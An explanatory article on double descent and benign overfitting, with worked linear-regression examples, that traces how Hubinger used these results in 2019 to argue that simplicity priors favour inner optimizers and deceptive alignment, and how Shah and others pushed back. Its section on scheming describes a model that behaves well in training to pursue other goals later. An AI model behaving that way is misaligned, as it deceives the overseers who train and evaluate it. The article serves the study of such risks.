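# Double descent and benign overfitting in arguments about AI alignment

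## What are double descent and benign overfitting?

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows. The peak tends to occur at the size where the model is just large enough to fit all of its training data. Benign overfitting is the related finding that some models fit every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels, and still predict new cases almost as well as any model could. Standard statistical teaching gave little reason to expect either result.

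In 2019, alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, began to base arguments on these results. Some took double descent as evidence that larger networks are simpler, and therefore more likely to contain a goal-seeking process that nobody designed. Later writers argued in the opposite direction, concluding from the good performance of very large networks on new data that fears of deceptive AI are overblown. Both arguments depend on exactly what the experiments and theorems established, and much of this can be seen in a model with two parameters.

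### The U-shaped curve and the second descent

In supervised learning, a training procedure adjusts a model's parameters, also called weights, until the model's outputs match the labels on a set of examples, such as photographs labeled with the object they show. Training error measures the model's mistakes on those examples. Test error measures its mistakes on new examples from the same source, and it is the one that matters when the model is used.

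In the classical account, test error reflects a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that comes from having too few parameters to represent the pattern in the data. A model with many parameters can also fit the random quirks of its particular sample, so a different sample would have produced a quite different model, and the resulting error is called variance. Adding parameters lowers bias and raises variance, so test error plotted against the number of parameters forms a U, with the best model at the bottom.

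*Deep Double Descent*, a blog post by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues that accompanies their paper of the same title, illustrates the U-shaped curve with polynomials fitted to noisy points from a cubic. A straight line misses many of the points, and a cubic does very well. As the degree rises further, the fit to the underlying curve gets worse, and it is terrible when the polynomial has just enough freedom to pass through every noisy point. A well-known textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman draws the usual conclusion that a model with zero training error will typically do badly on new data.

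Meanwhile, practitioners were ignoring this advice. They built neural networks large enough to reach zero training error easily, and the networks often predicted new data very well. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed a single curve that covers both the textbook account and this practice. Its left half is the familiar U, which ends at the interpolation threshold, the point at which a training procedure can only just fit its training data with near-zero error. (In this literature, to interpolate is to pass through every data point.) Test error is typically high at the threshold. Beyond it, test error falls again, and Belkin and colleagues claim that it typically drops below the bottom of the U. Models short of the threshold are called underparameterized, and models past it are called overparameterized.

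The cleanest experiment by Belkin and colleagues uses a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training only chooses how to combine N random features of each input. They fitted it to 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. With more than 10,000 features, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the digits perfectly, and they used the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. As N grew, test error first followed a U-shaped curve, then rose sharply at N = 10,000, where the model had no predictive ability, and then fell below the lowest point of the U.

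They found the same shape in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in ordinary networks with one hidden layer. For the ordinary networks, the threshold came where the number of parameters equalled the number of examples times the number of classes. With 4,000 digits in ten classes, that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. The same rule puts the threshold for ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, near a billion parameters. Many ImageNet models of the time had fewer than that, so even a very large network can be to the left of the threshold.

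The error comes down again past the threshold even though every model there fits the training data equally well. Belkin and colleagues' explanation is that a larger class of models contains more perfect fits, including some with smaller weights. In a one-dimensional illustration, they fitted ten points with 40 random features and again with 4,000. The norm of the weights, on a common scale, fell from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother. They describe this as a form of Occam's razor, in which the simplest function is the smoothest one that fits the data. Simplicity in this sense means small weights and smooth output, and has no direct connection to how short a description of the model would be.

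Rohin Shah was at first unconvinced by the experiments. In his Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, he objected that in several of them the training method itself changed at the threshold, though later evidence persuaded him that the effect was real. Belkin and colleagues coined the term *double descent*, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon back about three decades further, at least to work by Manfred Opper.

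### Three ways to cross the threshold

Counting parameters is a crude way to locate the threshold. Whether a network can fit its training data also depends on how long it trains, on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and on how hard the labels are to fit. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, in the paper *Deep Double Descent* (2019), replaced the parameter count with a quantity that they named effective model complexity: the largest number of training examples on which a given training procedure still reaches, on average, close to zero training error. In symbols,

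EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n examples ≤ ε }

where T stands for the whole procedure, architecture and optimizer and training time together, and ε is a small cut-off, which they set at 0.1. The interpolation threshold is then the point where EMC equals the number of examples actually in use. Older measures of complexity, such as the VC dimension, depend on the family of models and ignore how anyone trains them, so they cannot account for a peak that moves when only the training changes.

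The accompanying conjecture is that any change that raises EMC lowers test error, so long as EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples. When the two numbers are close, the same change may help or hurt. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is informal, since they have no principled way of choosing ε and no rule for the width of the band around the threshold where the effect is uncertain. These gaps make the conjecture hard to refute, and its support comes from the range of cases in which they found the peak where they expected it.

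Those cases covered three kinds of network. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the layer width of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, from very narrow to the normal 64 units in the first layer. They also varied the width of plain five-layer convolutional networks. For translation they used six-layer transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and varied the size of the vectors that represent each word. The image data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which hold small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The translation data were German-to-English TED talks and a set of English-to-French sentences. Training was long, at 4,000 passes through the images with the Adam optimizer or 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. In many of the image experiments they added label noise,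 giving up to 20% of the training examples a random wrong label.

Belkin and colleagues had described the *model-wise* form of double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues fixed the data and the training time and widened the network. ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise gave the full curve, with the peak at the width just large enough to fit the training set. The peak shifted towards larger networks with more label noise, more training examples, or random cropping and flipping of the images, all of which make a training set harder to fit. This suggests that the peak depends on the threshold at which a network can just fit its training set, rather than on a particular network size.

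*Epoch-wise* double descent occurs over the course of training a single network (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In a large network, test error fell, rose around the time training error approached zero, and then fell again, in some cases below its first minimum. In medium-sized networks, which only just reached zero training error by the end, test error fell and then rose. In small networks, it kept falling. This form of double descent means that longer training can undo overfitting, but Nakkiran and colleagues, who believed they were the first to propose it, saw it only where they had added label noise.

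The *sample-wise* form is the strangest, since it breaks the rule that more data never hurts. Extra examples lower the model-wise curve, but they also push its peak to the right, because a bigger training set takes a bigger network to fit. A transformer that is well past the threshold with 4,000 sentence pairs may be right at it with 18,000. At some intermediate sizes the shift outweighed the lowering, and the transformer translated worse after training on 4.5 times as much data. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects cancelled over a range of sizes, so four times the data brought no improvement.

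Double descent does not always appear. OpenAI's summary of the paper described it as an effect that occurs without early stopping (halting training once test error stops improving) or regularization (any added pressure towards simpler fits). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent generally does not show up in scaling studies of language models.

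Nakkiran and colleagues offer an intuition for why this happens. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the data, and forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels ruins its overall shape. Past the threshold, many models fit, some of them good, and SGD finds a good one "for reasons we don't yet understand", according to OpenAI's summary. The reasons are understood for linear regression.

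### Two weights, worked by hand

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each component of the input by a weight and adding up the results. Shah's newsletter contains an example with two weights. The true weights are (1, 1), so the correct label for any input is the sum of its two components. There are two training points. The input (−1, 3) should have the label 2, but noise raised it to 3. The input (0, 1) should have the label 1, but noise lowered it to 0.

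A perfect fit has to satisfy −w₁ + 3w₂ = 3 and w₂ = 0, so the only solution is (−3, 0). Its squared distance from the true weights (1, 1) is (−3 − 1)² + (0 − 1)² = 17. For test inputs whose components are independent, with mean zero and variance one, this squared distance equals the extra test error on top of the unavoidable noise. Ignoring the data and setting both weights to zero would give a squared distance of 2.

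Each label was off by only 1, but the result is 17 because the two inputs point in nearly the same direction, about 18 degrees apart, so the data carry little information about w₁ on its own. Isolating w₁ requires subtracting three times the second equation from the first. This triples the error in the second label and adds it to the error in the first, so w₁ ends up 1 + 3 = 4 away from its true value.

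Removing the second point leaves one equation for two unknowns, so a whole line of weight settings fits it perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights converges to the minimum-norm solution, because every step moves the weights only along the direction of some training input. With a single point, the solution is the label times the input, divided by the squared length of the input: 3 × (−1, 3) / 10 = (−0.3, 0.9). Its squared distance from the true weights is 1.3² + 0.1² = 1.70, a tenth of the error with both points. Like the model trained on both points, this one fits a wrong label exactly, but its weights are much smaller, with a sum of squares of 0.9 instead of 9.

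More data helps too, once there is enough of it. Add a third point, (1, 0), and let noise raise its label from 1 to 2. No pair of weights fits all three points, and the least-squares fit is about (1.55, 1.36), at a squared distance of 0.43 from the true weights. The errors with one, two and three training points are thus 1.70, 17 and 0.43, a small example of sample-wise double descent.

### The average case

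A single unlucky pair of points proves little, but the average over random data has the same peak. Take n training examples with d input components each, every component an independent draw from a standard Gaussian distribution. Inputs of this kind are isotropic, meaning that no direction is special. Let β stand for the true weights, |β|² for the sum of their squares, and s² for the variance of the noise in the labels. The average squared distance between the minimum-norm solution and the truth is then

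below the threshold (d < n − 1): s²d / (n − d − 1)

above the threshold (d > n + 1): s²n / (d − n − 1) + |β|²(1 − n/d)

and it is infinite in between.

Below the threshold, the only error comes from noise fitted into the weights. As in the two-point example, this error grows without limit as d approaches n, because each new input points mostly in directions that earlier inputs already cover, and the small part that is new has to determine a weight by itself. Above the threshold, the same noise term appears with n and d exchanged, and it shrinks as d grows because the fit can spread the noise over many weights. There is also a second error term, because the n inputs span only n of the d directions and the minimum-norm solution puts no weight on the rest. On average, the solution loses a share 1 − n/d of the true signal.

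*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves the limit of both expressions for large n and d, where the −1 in each denominator drops out. It credits exact results for Gaussian data to a separate 2019 paper by Belkin, Hsu and Xu. At n = 100, the −1 matters only close to the threshold. For d = 90, the limit gives 9s² and the exact formula gives 10s².

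The values below are for n = 100 and |β|² = 1, with two levels of noise. A model with all its weights at zero scores 1 in every row.

| d | Error | With s² = 1 | With s² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 s² | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 1.02 s² | 1.02 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 10 s² | 10 | 2.5 |
| 110 | 11.1 s² + 0.09 | 11.2 | 2.87 |
| 200 | 1.01 s² + 0.50 | 1.51 | 0.75 |
| 1000 | 0.11 s² + 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.93 |

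Both columns show the second descent, but in neither does the error come close to its lowest value on the left. With s² = 1 the error falls from 11.2 to 1.01, which is still no better than ignoring the data. With s² = 0.25 the second descent reaches its low point at d = 200, and the error then rises back towards 1, so the error with 1,000 inputs is higher than with 200 and more than three times the error with 50. The table also lacks the usual U-shaped curve on the left. The model can represent the true pattern at every d shown, so extra inputs have no bias to remove and the error only rises on the way to the threshold. Hastie and colleagues show that for isotropic inputs, when the model contains all the true inputs, the global minimum always lies below the threshold. They also find that a well-chosen penalty on large weights beats the minimum-norm solution at every size in this setting.

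Under other assumptions about the data, the second descent goes below the first minimum. If the true function depends on inputs that the model lacks, each added input supplies some of the missing signal, and when enough is missing, the best model can lie past the threshold. In the most favourable case that Hastie and colleagues study, the output depends on a few hidden factors, and each input is a noisy reading of those factors. Adding inputs then gives more readings of the same factors, and for natural choices of the parameters the error keeps falling past the threshold, with its minimum at infinite overparameterization. They note that this resembles what people see in neural networks. The drop from the peak therefore comes from the mathematics of fitting, but its depth depends on the structure of the data, so double descent alone does not imply that bigger models are better.

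The formula also covers sample-wise double descent. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, plots a case with d = 1,000, |β|² = 1 and s² = 0.01. The error rises nearly sixfold, from about 0.19 with 900 examples to about 1.1 with 990. With 2,000 examples, it is 0.01.

ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* reports the peak for linear regression on a synthetic dataset and on real data for Californian house prices, diabetes and the World Health Organization's life-expectancy figures. It attributes the peak to three conditions. The training inputs must vary very little in some direction, the test inputs must vary in that direction, and even the best linear model must leave some error in predicting the labels. Removing any one of these conditions shrinks or eliminates the peak. The remaining error can come from random noise or from a curved relationship that no straight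 line can fit. On the life-expectancy data, test error did not fall to a low level past the threshold.

### Benign overfitting, and three terms from the alignment debate

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training data exactly while test error stays close to the best achievable. This is a stronger condition than double descent, because test error can fall a long way from its peak and still end far above the best achievable. At the right-hand ends of both columns in the table, the overfitting is not benign, because the models fit every noisy label but predict about as well as a model that outputs zero. Belkin and colleagues noted that networks and other models had come near the best possible test results after training on heavily corrupted data, and later theorems give conditions under which linear regression overfits benignly.

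Inductive bias is whatever makes a training procedure prefer one model over another that fits the data equally well. Past the interpolation threshold, many models fit the training data exactly, so inductive bias alone determines which one training finds. Linear regression trained from zero weights favours the minimum-norm solution, but which function that is depends on how the inputs are represented. The *Deep Double Descent* post shows a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every noisy point yet stays close to the true cubic. A commenter pointed out that the polynomial's basis functions were scaled in a way that favoured low degrees, and found that the high-degree fit overfitted badly once they were rescaled to equal size. Nakkiran and colleagues agreed that the scaling mattered, and described the rescaled fit as a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes.

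An inner optimizer is a trained model that searches for actions that score well on an internal objective. Older alignment papers call it a mesa-optimizer. Training is a search over weights for a model with low error, and the worry is that the model it finds may run its own search for something slightly different. For example, a network might learn to get through mazes in which the exit always has a green door. The result could be a set of rules about when to turn left, a planner that looks for routes to the exit, or a planner that looks for routes to green doors. All three have the same training error.

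Scheming, which the older sources call deceptive alignment, is behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. The green-door planner has the wrong target but is not a schemer, and a single maze with a red exit would expose it. A schemer would have to represent that it is in training and do what its trainers want for that reason, so it would pass that test too. Training error therefore can't distinguish a schemer from a model with the intended goal, and which of the two a training run produces depends on inductive bias.

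## How did double descent enter alignment writing?

Predicting whether training will produce a schemer requires evidence about inductive bias, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought double descent provided some. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which he wrote with Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant, introduced the term mesa-optimizer.

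Hubinger and his co-authors gave several reasons to expect that training would produce inner optimizers, and one is that search is simple. A network that solves mazes could store a long list of the right turns for every maze it has seen, or it could contain a short procedure that tries out routes and keeps the ones that reach the exit. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Hubinger said search can "compress really complex policies into relatively simple search procedures", where a policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation. A training procedure that favours simple models would then favour search. He also said he had no idea how often existing networks were inner optimizers, and guessed that most were not, so the argument was mainly about future systems.

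A weak point in this reasoning is that a very large network has room for a very long list, so the pressure to compress might disappear as networks grow. Hubinger asked, "as ML moves to larger and larger models, why should that matter?" After he read Belkin and colleagues, he included double descent in his talks on the paper as the answer.

### The first post

In early December 2019, on the day that Nakkiran and colleagues released their paper, Hubinger (2019) published *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much alignment research appears. Most of the post explains the experiments to readers who had not heard of them. Like Nakkiran and colleagues, Hubinger thought that very few models fit the training data at the threshold and many fit it past the threshold, which lets SGD's inductive bias "shine through". He found it "pretty magical" that the model SGD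 then selects also does well on new data.

Hubinger connected this to safety in a single paragraph. He took the result as strong evidence that modern machine learning depends on implicit simplicity and speed priors, which are biases towards functions that are simple or quick to compute. He argued that such biases produce strong incentives for inner optimizers, because optimizers are simple and compressed. He also argued that they encourage what he and his co-authors call pseudo-alignment, in which an inner optimizer pursues a proxy that matches the intended goal during training, like the planner that looks for green doors. Such a proxy can be simpler or faster to compute than the goal itself. He claimed only that strong priors "could also produce an incentive" for deceptive alignment, relying on two older arguments that the shortest program or the smallest circuit that performs a task might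 contain a process with aims of its own.

Hubinger added the connection to inner optimizers. Nakkiran and colleagues had not called the implicit bias of SGD a preference for simplicity. Preetum Nakkiran, the paper's first author, commented on Hubinger's post, but about the polynomial example rather than inner optimizers.

The word *simple* came from Belkin and colleagues, who used it to mean smooth, as measured by a norm. Hubinger quoted their passage on Occam's razor with two alterations, both marked with square brackets. One replaced the phrase about choosing the smoothest function with "the inductive bias", and the other removed the words about smaller norm. Someone who knew only the post would see an appeal to the simplest explanation with no sign that simple meant smooth. The argument about search needs a different meaning, in which a search procedure is simple because it has a short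 description.

The condition about label noise also became weaker in Hubinger's post. In *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) summarized their finding as double descent in machine translation and in image classification "in the presence of label noise". Hubinger called double descent "a highly universal phenomenon in modern deep learning" and described label noise as exaggerating the peak. That description is partly true, since some peaks appear without added noise, but they are small.

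Hubinger ended his post by asking which inductive biases make interpolation work so well, and called this the most important question that the paper left unanswered. He claimed that these biases favour simplicity and speed, but acknowledged that nobody really understands them.

Hubinger discussed two candidate explanations. Keskar and colleagues had proposed that SGD jumps out of narrow minima and settles in broad ones, which tend to generalize. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which any small change raises the training error, and it is broad if the error rises slowly. But Dinh and colleagues had shown that sharp minima can generalize too. In some networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by a constant and dividing those of the next layer by the same constant makes the minimum sharp without changing the function. A commenter replied that SGD seems unlikely to find such contrived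 solutions, so breadth and good generalization could still go together in practice, and Hubinger added a note to the post saying so.

The other candidate was Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains, by chance, small subnetworks that are already close to a good solution before training begins. Hubinger suggested, in what he labeled as speculation, that a network at the threshold has to use all of its capacity to fit the data, while a larger one can rely on these subnetworks and ignore the rest. As he described them, neither hypothesis is about description length.

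### "Inductive biases stick around"

Later that month, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Rohin Shah asked Hubinger why he thought double descent was so important. Hubinger realized he had not fully explained this and wrote a follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around* (Hubinger, 2019), which appeared on 18 December. Its argument can be set out in six steps.

1. Among models that fit the same training data perfectly, larger ones predict new data better than smaller ones.
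2. Since these models fit the training data equally well, the improvement must come from inductive bias. A larger network gives SGD more perfect fits to choose from, and SGD finds one that suits its bias better.
3. SGD's inductive bias is approximately a preference for simplicity.
4. Past the interpolation threshold, larger models are therefore simpler than smaller ones.
5. Inner optimizers are simple, compressed policies.
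6. Making models larger therefore does not remove the pressure towards inner optimizers, and the worry about them does not fade with scale.

The experiments directly support only the opening claim, and only where the second descent appears. Much of the rest depends on the claim that SGD prefers simplicity, which Hubinger introduced with the words "if you buy that". He explains in a footnote why he expects larger models to be simpler. If Occam's razor is the right prior and two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the one that generalizes better must be simpler. Hubinger thus infers simplicity from good test performance. It is a separate question whether models that are simple in this sense are also the compressed policies of step 5.

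Hubinger tried to say what he meant by "simpler". He set aside the number of parameters, since by that measure larger models are always more complicated. He also considered Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. He doubted that larger networks have lower Kolmogorov complexity, but only for what he called the boring reason that an exact description of the weights has to include all the noise in them. He suspected that larger models would have less "essential complexity" if one could count only that, but he proposed no way to measure it.

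He also limited the claim to models with zero training error. He accepted that larger models can have more essential complexity than smaller ones when training error is above zero.

Hubinger weakened the final sentence of his post in response to a reader's comment. He had originally written that larger models generalize better because "they're actually simpler", not because they are more complex. The reader asked whether this meant that a person's concept of a dog must be simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger replied that double descent "definitely" supports the claim only for a fixed dataset and zero training error, though he thought larger models also generally tended to find simpler solutions. A human brain has learned from far more data, so its concept of a dog is probably more complicated. He then changed the sentence to say that larger models can generalize better both because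 they fit the data more closely and because they are simpler.

### The belief he was arguing against

The follow-up was directed at what Hubinger called a myth, the belief that simplicity will stop mattering as machine learning becomes more powerful. He had heard people support it with a fact about Bayesian inference, in which one starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates on data. For two hypotheses A and B, the rule is

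P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B) × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

The first ratio on the right is the prior, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better A accounts for the data. Suppose that A starts out 1,000 times less probable than B, but each new observation is on average 1.2 times as probable under A. After 38 observations, the likelihood ratio is about 1,020, so A is now slightly more probable than B. With enough data, the prior hardly matters unless it gave A a probability of zero. If inductive bias is a kind of prior, one might expect larger datasets to make it irrelevant too.

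The conclusion fails when both hypotheses fit the data equally well. The likelihood ratio is then 1 however much data there is, and A remains 1,000 times less probable than B. Hubinger argued that networks past the interpolation threshold are in this position. All the gains past the threshold must then come from what he called the implicit prior, which the architecture and SGD impose without any explicit penalty on complexity. If most modern machine learning takes place there, the most successful techniques will be those best at finding the "actually simplest" model that fits.

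One commenter objected that Hubinger had conflated increasing the data with increasing the model size. More data reduces the influence of inductive bias if model size is fixed, as the supposed myth implies, but a larger model increases it if the dataset is fixed, because the data no longer determine a single solution. Double descent is consistent with both effects. Developers increase model and dataset size together, so the argument applies to real systems only if their models can still fit all the data.

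Hubinger also described the double descent curve in Bayesian terms. He imagined a training procedure that can choose from more and more hypotheses as it runs and always picks the one with the highest posterior probability. He suspected that, with noisy data, the procedure would first go through a "likelihood descent", finding hypotheses that fit better and better until it starts to fit the noise near the threshold. It would then go through a "prior descent", moving to hypotheses with higher prior probability because the fit can no longer improve.

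A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Probabilities are easier to compare in bits, where a probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits and multiplying probabilities means adding their bits. The procedure picks the model with the fewest total bits, and the four models become available in the order of the rows.

| Model | Prior cost | Cost of misfit | Total | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
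| Crude rule | 10 | 90 | 100 | High |
| Good rule | 20 | 50 | 70 | Low |
| Tangled fit to every label | 65 | 0 | 65 | High |
| Good rule plus a list of exceptions | 60 | 0 | 60 | Low |

Each model has a lower total than the one before, so the procedure adopts them in order. As it does, test error falls, rises and falls again. The misfit drops from 90 to 0 over the first three rows, which is the likelihood descent. The last step lowers only the prior cost. The final model handles new cases as the good rule would, even though it has memorized every wrong label.

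Shah commented that this kind of double descent requires the best hypothesis to be unavailable at first, and Hubinger agreed that this was his model. If all four models were available from the start, the procedure would choose the last one immediately and there would be no peak. Shah also pointed out that a Bayesian procedure weighs the prior throughout, so it might never memorize the noise. For example, if the tangled fit had a prior penalty of 75 bits, the procedure would keep the good rule until the last model arrived. Hubinger accepted this for true Bayesian inference but thought that current machine learning might give the prior too little weight compared with the fit. He considered this another reason to expect inductive biases to matter more as methods improve.

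### Shah's newsletters

Shah's Alignment Newsletter brought the result to readers who might not read machine learning papers. Issue 77, published on 18 December 2019, had OpenAI's post on double descent as its first highlight. It also covered the paper by Belkin and colleagues, Nakkiran's paper on linear regression and Hubinger's first post. Issue 78 summarized Hubinger's follow-up about a week later. The *Double Descent* page on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research, lists only five posts, and two of them are issues of this newsletter.

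The newsletter included some details that Hubinger had left out. Shah wrote that most of the results of Nakkiran and colleagues appeared only with label noise, that the peaks without it were quite small, and that people usually train wider ResNets than those in the paper. He still accepted the effect as real, even though it went against all of his intuitions.

Shah had earlier objected that the training method changed at the threshold in all three of Belkin and colleagues' experiments. In the one with random features, training began to favour small weights only after the threshold. For decision trees, Belkin and colleagues enlarged a single tree up to the threshold and then started averaging several trees, which was already known to reduce error. For small neural networks, they started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of the previous, smaller one, and stopped doing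 so above it. Test accuracy at the threshold was about 80% with this reuse of weights and 85% without it, and Shah thought the reuse had almost certainly made the peak in test error look larger. He now considered himself wrong about double descent, but he did not withdraw these criticisms.

Shah was still puzzled by the usual explanation. He reasoned that if SGD has a bias towards models that generalize, the bias should operate throughout training and so should also help at the interpolation threshold. Hubinger replied that training selects models by their error and uses inductive bias only to choose between models with equal error, of which there are few at the threshold. Shah answered that developers commonly penalize large weights from the first step of training, and that this penalty does more than break ties. He then read Nakkiran's paper on linear regression and accepted its minimum-norm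 explanation of double descent when model size or dataset size changes, but he could not see how it would explain a second descent during the training of a single network.

In issue 78 he summarized Hubinger's argument fairly, including the conclusion that double descent strengthens the case for inner optimizers, but he was much more skeptical himself. He did not accept that double descent always occurs, so he tended not to believe counterintuitive conclusions that rest on it, such as the claim that larger models are simpler. He also expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterized because so much data would be available to them, and noted that even the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, could not fit all of its training data. In that case the behaviour of models past the threshold would not matter much.

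Shah also did not want the worry about inner optimizers to depend on any of this. He thought of humans as underparameterized too, since they cannot recall everything they have seen, but they clearly pursue goals of their own. In the same issue he endorsed a post in which Matthew Barnett argued that defining inner optimizers by an explicit internal search was too narrow. Shah was more concerned about systems that competently pursue the wrong objective in new situations, whether or not they contain a search.

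A commenter, apparently Hubinger, replied under the issue and agreed that artificial general intelligence would probably be "quite underparameterized", but maintained that double descent still demonstrates the important point that larger models can do better by being simpler, not only by fitting more data. The concession matters because, if the most capable systems cannot fit their training data, the comparison between perfect fits in step 1 does not describe them, and the case for step 6 has to rest on a looser analogy.

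After his newsletter covered a paper that measured bias and variance separately, Shah settled on a different explanation of double descent, in which the peak appears when bias starts high and variance later outweighs it. He wrote that his opinions on Hubinger's underlying claims had always been nearly independent of his belief in double descent. He suggested rewriting both posts around the new explanation and guessed that their arguments would not survive, though he said he had not thought about it much. He had changed his mind about whether double descent was real but remained doubtful about its use in alignment.

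### Votes and readers

In January 2021, LessWrong's users voted on the best posts of 2019. According to the site's *2019 Review* results (2021), 88 people took part and 116 posts were on the ballot. Established users ranked the introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimization" second, behind Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like". Hubinger's first post on double descent did not reach the top 15.

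The follow-up was not on the ballot because nobody had nominated it. At least two reviewers regretted this and wanted the follow-up included as an addendum if the first post was selected. It had also scored lower when it appeared, with 64 points against 158 for the first post. The most popular account of double descent on the forum therefore mostly explained the experiments and had one paragraph on inner optimizers, while the full argument was in the less popular follow-up.

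Some readers said the first post had changed how they thought. One, who claimed no expertise in machine learning, wrote that understanding double descent "has shaped my AI timelines to a noticeable degree" (timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability), but did not say in which direction. Another ranked double descent among the most striking discoveries in machine learning of the past 20 years. A third used the post as a mental hook for other ideas but found the implications of double descent tricky to interpret.

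Others focused on the claim that bigger models can be simpler. One reviewer thought this idea was very important and compared models to machines with knobs. If a machine has too few knobs, each one has to serve several purposes, which gets messy, but a machine with plenty of knobs can do the natural thing directly. Another treated double descent as strong evidence that SGD has something like a simplicity prior, and thought this prior might generalize badly by encouraging deceptive alignment.

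Several commenters disagreed, arguing that stopping training early makes the peak disappear, or that "simple" was being used to mean both "smooth" and "having a short description."

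## When does double descent appear, and do large language models meet the conditions?

Hubinger called double descent highly universal, but the experiments he relied on show a clear peak in test error only under certain conditions. The data must contain labels that are hard for the model to predict, training must continue long after test error stops improving, and any penalty on large weights must be weak. Large language models may not meet a more basic condition, which is fitting their training data closely enough to reach the interpolation threshold.

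### Label noise

Nakkiran and colleagues list the settings they tried and note which ones showed a peak in test error as model size or training time increased. These are the main settings.

| Network and data | Over model size, no added noise | Over training time, no added noise | With 10% or 20% label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | No peak | No peak | Both peaks |
| Convolutional network with SGD, CIFAR-10 | No peak | No peak | Both peaks |
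| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Peak | No peak | Both peaks |
| Convolutional network with SGD, CIFAR-100 | Peak | No peak | Not listed |
| Transformers, translation | Peak | No peak | Not listed |

Without added label noise, a peak in test error over model size appears mostly on harder tasks. CIFAR-100 has as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so a network gets a tenth as many examples of each. On clean CIFAR-10, the ResNets' test error only flattens near the threshold, and a peak forms as label noise increases. The optimizer also matters. On clean CIFAR-10, the plain convolutional networks had a peak with Adam but not with SGD.

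Nakkiran and colleagues do not think wrong labels are essential to double descent. They regard added noise as a convenient way to make a task harder, and support this with a thought experiment. Suppose someone changes 20% of the labels according to a fixed rule that is too complicated for any network in the experiment to learn. An ideal classifier would lose no accuracy, because it could undo the rule. The networks would perform as poorly as they do with random labels, so the test error curve should look the same. On this view, double descent depends on whether any model of the kind being trained can represent the true pattern. Statisticians call a family of models misspecified if none of its members can.

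The paper that led Shah to his later explanation, *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), explains simply why noise has this effect. As networks grow, bias falls steadily, while variance rises and then falls. Test error combines the two, so its shape depends on their relative sizes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five networks of increasing size have a bias of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If their variance is 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1, the error falls throughout, from 17 to 10, 8, 4 and 2. Tripling the variance gives errors of 19, 14, 16, 8 and 4, which is double descent. Multiplying it by ten gives a single hump of 26, 28, 44, 22 and 11. In the paper's experiments, test error usually fell steadily, but random labels raised the variance enough to produce double descent.

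*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that the larger networks it tested consistently had lower test error, but that a peak in test error at the interpolation threshold is not a universal feature of deep learning. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found that a peak over training time requires a critical amount of label noise.

The absence of a peak does not refute Hubinger's argument, because its first step depends only on improvement past the threshold, which the experiments find far more often than the peak. But the peak was his reason for thinking that something new takes over at the threshold, and a smoothly falling curve shows no sign of such a change.

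### Why long training matters

Linear regression shows why noise does little harm unless training also runs to completion. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*, a tutorial by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, expresses the part of the prediction error that causes the peak as a sum over directions in the space of inputs:

Σᵣ (1/σᵣ) × (x · vᵣ) × (uᵣ · E)

Here vᵣ is a direction, and the singular value σᵣ measures how much the training inputs vary along it. The term x · vᵣ is how far the test input x extends in that direction. E lists the errors that even the best linear model would make on the training labels, and uᵣ · E is the part of those errors that the fit turns into weight along vᵣ. The three factors express the tutorial's three conditions for a peak, so a direction adds a large error only if all three are large.

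The earlier example with two training points has two directions, with squared singular values of about 10.9 and 0.09. The weak direction accounts for 16.96 of the squared distance of 17 between the fitted and true weights.

Gradient descent fits strong directions much faster than weak ones. In the example, with a step size of 0.09, a single step from zero covers 98% of the distance along the strong direction and less than 1% along the weak one. Stopping there gives weights of (−0.27, 0.81), whose squared distance from the true weights is 1.65. After 84 steps, training has covered half the distance along the weak direction, and the squared distance has risen to about 7. After 500 steps it is 16.6. All the training beyond the first step or so fits the noise, so anyone watching the test error would have stopped long before most of this increase.

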